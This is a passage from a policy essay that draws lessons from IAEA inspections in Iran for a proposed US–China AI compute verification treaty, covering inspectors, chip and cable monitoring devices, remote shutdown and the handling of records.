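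The draft allows a researcher's own government to oversee interviews and asks for reports that leave out as much sensitive information as possible. Keeping the interview notes in the researcher's country would be a sensible further step. Both sides should also sign a record of every meeting. Such a record could have settled whether Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan had met IAEA inspectors.

Using whistleblowers would cause more trouble. The draft offers them and their families asylum, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that paying them might look like paying citizens to betray their country. Iran raised its fears about the American reward offer with the IAEA, even though the IAEA had not made the offer. An inspectorate that recruited informants itself would attract much more suspicion. That is a reason to have a separate body recruit them, although inspectors would then have to rely on that body's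 judgement of whether a tip is credible.

### Monitoring devices on chips and cables

A government would worry that a rival's spies had altered the monitoring devices before they arrived. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They think it would be easier to put simpler devices elsewhere in the data centre. Both sides could examine these, or even make them together in an older chip factory.

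Iran's experience gives this idea some support. Iran accepted IAEA cameras in three workshops after its officials had examined a sample camera, but it removed 27 cameras a few months later when the Board criticised it over another matter. Joint examination can address a technical suspicion, but a government may still remove the device later for political reasons.

The devices for AI would also be much more intrusive than the cameras at Karaj. A camera records a room, and tampering with it might help someone aim a missile. But a device on a network cable may handle the model's weights, so someone who tampered with it could steal the model. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post about a design by a researcher named Cankaya, argues that rivals can agree to physical inspections but probably not to a chip that both must trust. The design uses optical splitters, simple parts that divide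 the light in a fibre-optic cable to send a copy of the signal down a second path. A splitter is easier to examine than a chip, but someone still has to control what happens to the copy.

The most worrying device in the MIRI draft could switch off chips remotely if the coalition could not verify compliance. A hacker who gained control of it could shut down a data centre without a bomb. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any remote shutdown. This would help against a single government that abused its power, but not necessarily against a hacker who bypassed the approvals. Iran's investigators suspected cameras that could not even transmit, so it is hard to imagine a government in Iran's position accepting a remote off switch.

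### Inspectors inside the data centre

Rivals have accepted each other's inspectors before. The Alva Myrdal Centre notes that Soviet inspectors worked at a plant in Utah under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But in earlier talks, the number of visits was hard to agree on. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Each visit could reassure the inspecting country but also gave it a chance to spy. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections of suspected sites a year in each country, in addition to continuous monitoring of declared sites.

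For training runs between the two limits, the draft requires American and Chinese inspectors to be in the building and give written approval. The inspectors may not remove data or storage devices. Iran's experience supports this rule, but the Fordow pages that two IAEA inspectors took to Vienna show that a rule alone is not enough. A data centre would need to check inspectors as they leave, since one drive could hold far more than a few pages of drawings. Everyone should go through the same checks, so that inspectors have no reason to feel singled out by guards.

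The inspected country and the country that asked for a surprise inspection would both have to approve the team. The draft does not limit how many inspectors a government may reject. Iran used a similar right in 2023 to remove some of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. A better rule would let a government reject anyone without explanation but require it to keep a minimum number of qualified inspectors at work.

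It is less clear who should employ the inspectors. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that international institutions carried out a disproportionate share of inspections between adversaries, which suggests that a credible institution matters. It recommends starting with governments overseeing AI laboratories while preparing an international body. The IAEA's independence did not protect it from Iran's accusations. But UNSCOM, which relied on experts lent by governments, became entangled in actual spying, so Iran's complaints are a poor argument for returning to inspectors lent by governments.

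Software could replace some of the visits. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods suggests that AI systems might classify the work on the chips without leaking sensitive data. An operator could erase such a system after each inspection, which is impossible with a human inspector's memory. But both sides would have to trust the system, and a company might learn to fool it.

### Stored records and reports

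Iran's experience most clearly supports sending less information to headquarters. IAEA reports routinely reach the press early, and Iran itself acquired confidential agency documents, so an AI inspectorate should assume that outsiders will obtain some of its files too. It could tell most member governments only whether a data centre had passed inspection, and keep the technical details on site. The MIRI draft instead requires sharing everything with two governments, and this clause most needs rewriting.

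Keeping records in the inspected country also lets that country withhold them. While Iran held the IAEA's camera recordings under seal, nobody could leak them from Vienna, but Iran could use access to them as a bargaining chip. The commitments that Harack and colleagues propose would show whether a company had altered its records, but they could not recover records it had deleted or force it to hand over the rest.

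One remedy would be to store an encrypted copy in the neutral data centre from the start and divide the key between the two sides. The treaty would also need to set a date for checking the records, regardless of sanctions or any other dispute. Either side could still withhold its part of the key, but that would be an obvious breach of the treaty, whereas Iran kept the recordings under an arrangement the IAEA had accepted.

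### Where the comparison fails

The leak feared in Iran's case would have told an attacker where to strike, whereas a leak from an AI inspection could give away the most valuable thing in the building, the model's weights. Inspectors may notice the theft of 25 kg of uranium because the store is 25 kg short, but a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, and the owner cannot make them secret again. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to rely more on never holding such data than on punishing people who lose it.

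AI work may also leave no trace. Inspectors found uranium particles at Iranian sites many years after the suspected work there, but swabbing a chip would not reveal what it calculated last year. If the sensors are off for two days, the evidence may be permanently lost. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but the company in the example could break its limit in little more than a day. A three-month delay before anyone saw the recordings, as in Iran in 2021, would be far too long.

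The rules would also become outdated quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had previously taken 27 times as many. The draft would restrict research to slow this trend, and it lets the coalition's director-general tighten the limits immediately for up to 30 days. But while the IAEA's cameras could do the same job for years, each change to these rules could require new devices and tests, giving somebody another chance to suspect a trick.

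An AI inspectorate would also have to depend on devices more than the IAEA does, because it would have far more to inspect. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre. Harack and colleagues write that there are already millions of AI chips, too many for people to inspect repeatedly. Iran's dispute over cameras may therefore be a better guide to the future of AI inspection than the accusations against individual inspectors.

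The largest difference is that Iran could not deter the attacks of 2025 and 2026, whereas the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so bombing a data centre in either country would be extremely dangerous. Countries that can retaliate may be able to reveal more. Under the 1991 START treaty, Washington and Moscow exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons. They also inspected each other, which gave each a reason to protect the other's secrets, whereas Iran has no inspectors in Israel or the United States. Two AI powers would probably worry more about theft, hacking and covert sabotage than about air strikes.

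The United States and China would also find it easier to refuse inspections. Under the MIRI draft, a surprise inspection needs the agreement of every member of its Executive Council, which at first means those two countries, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A smaller country with large data centres would have no such veto. It would have to declare where its chips were, and governments that had read the declaration could attack it. Iran's experience is most relevant to such countries, and the draft depends on their cooperation because it is meant to cover every large cluster of chips in the world.
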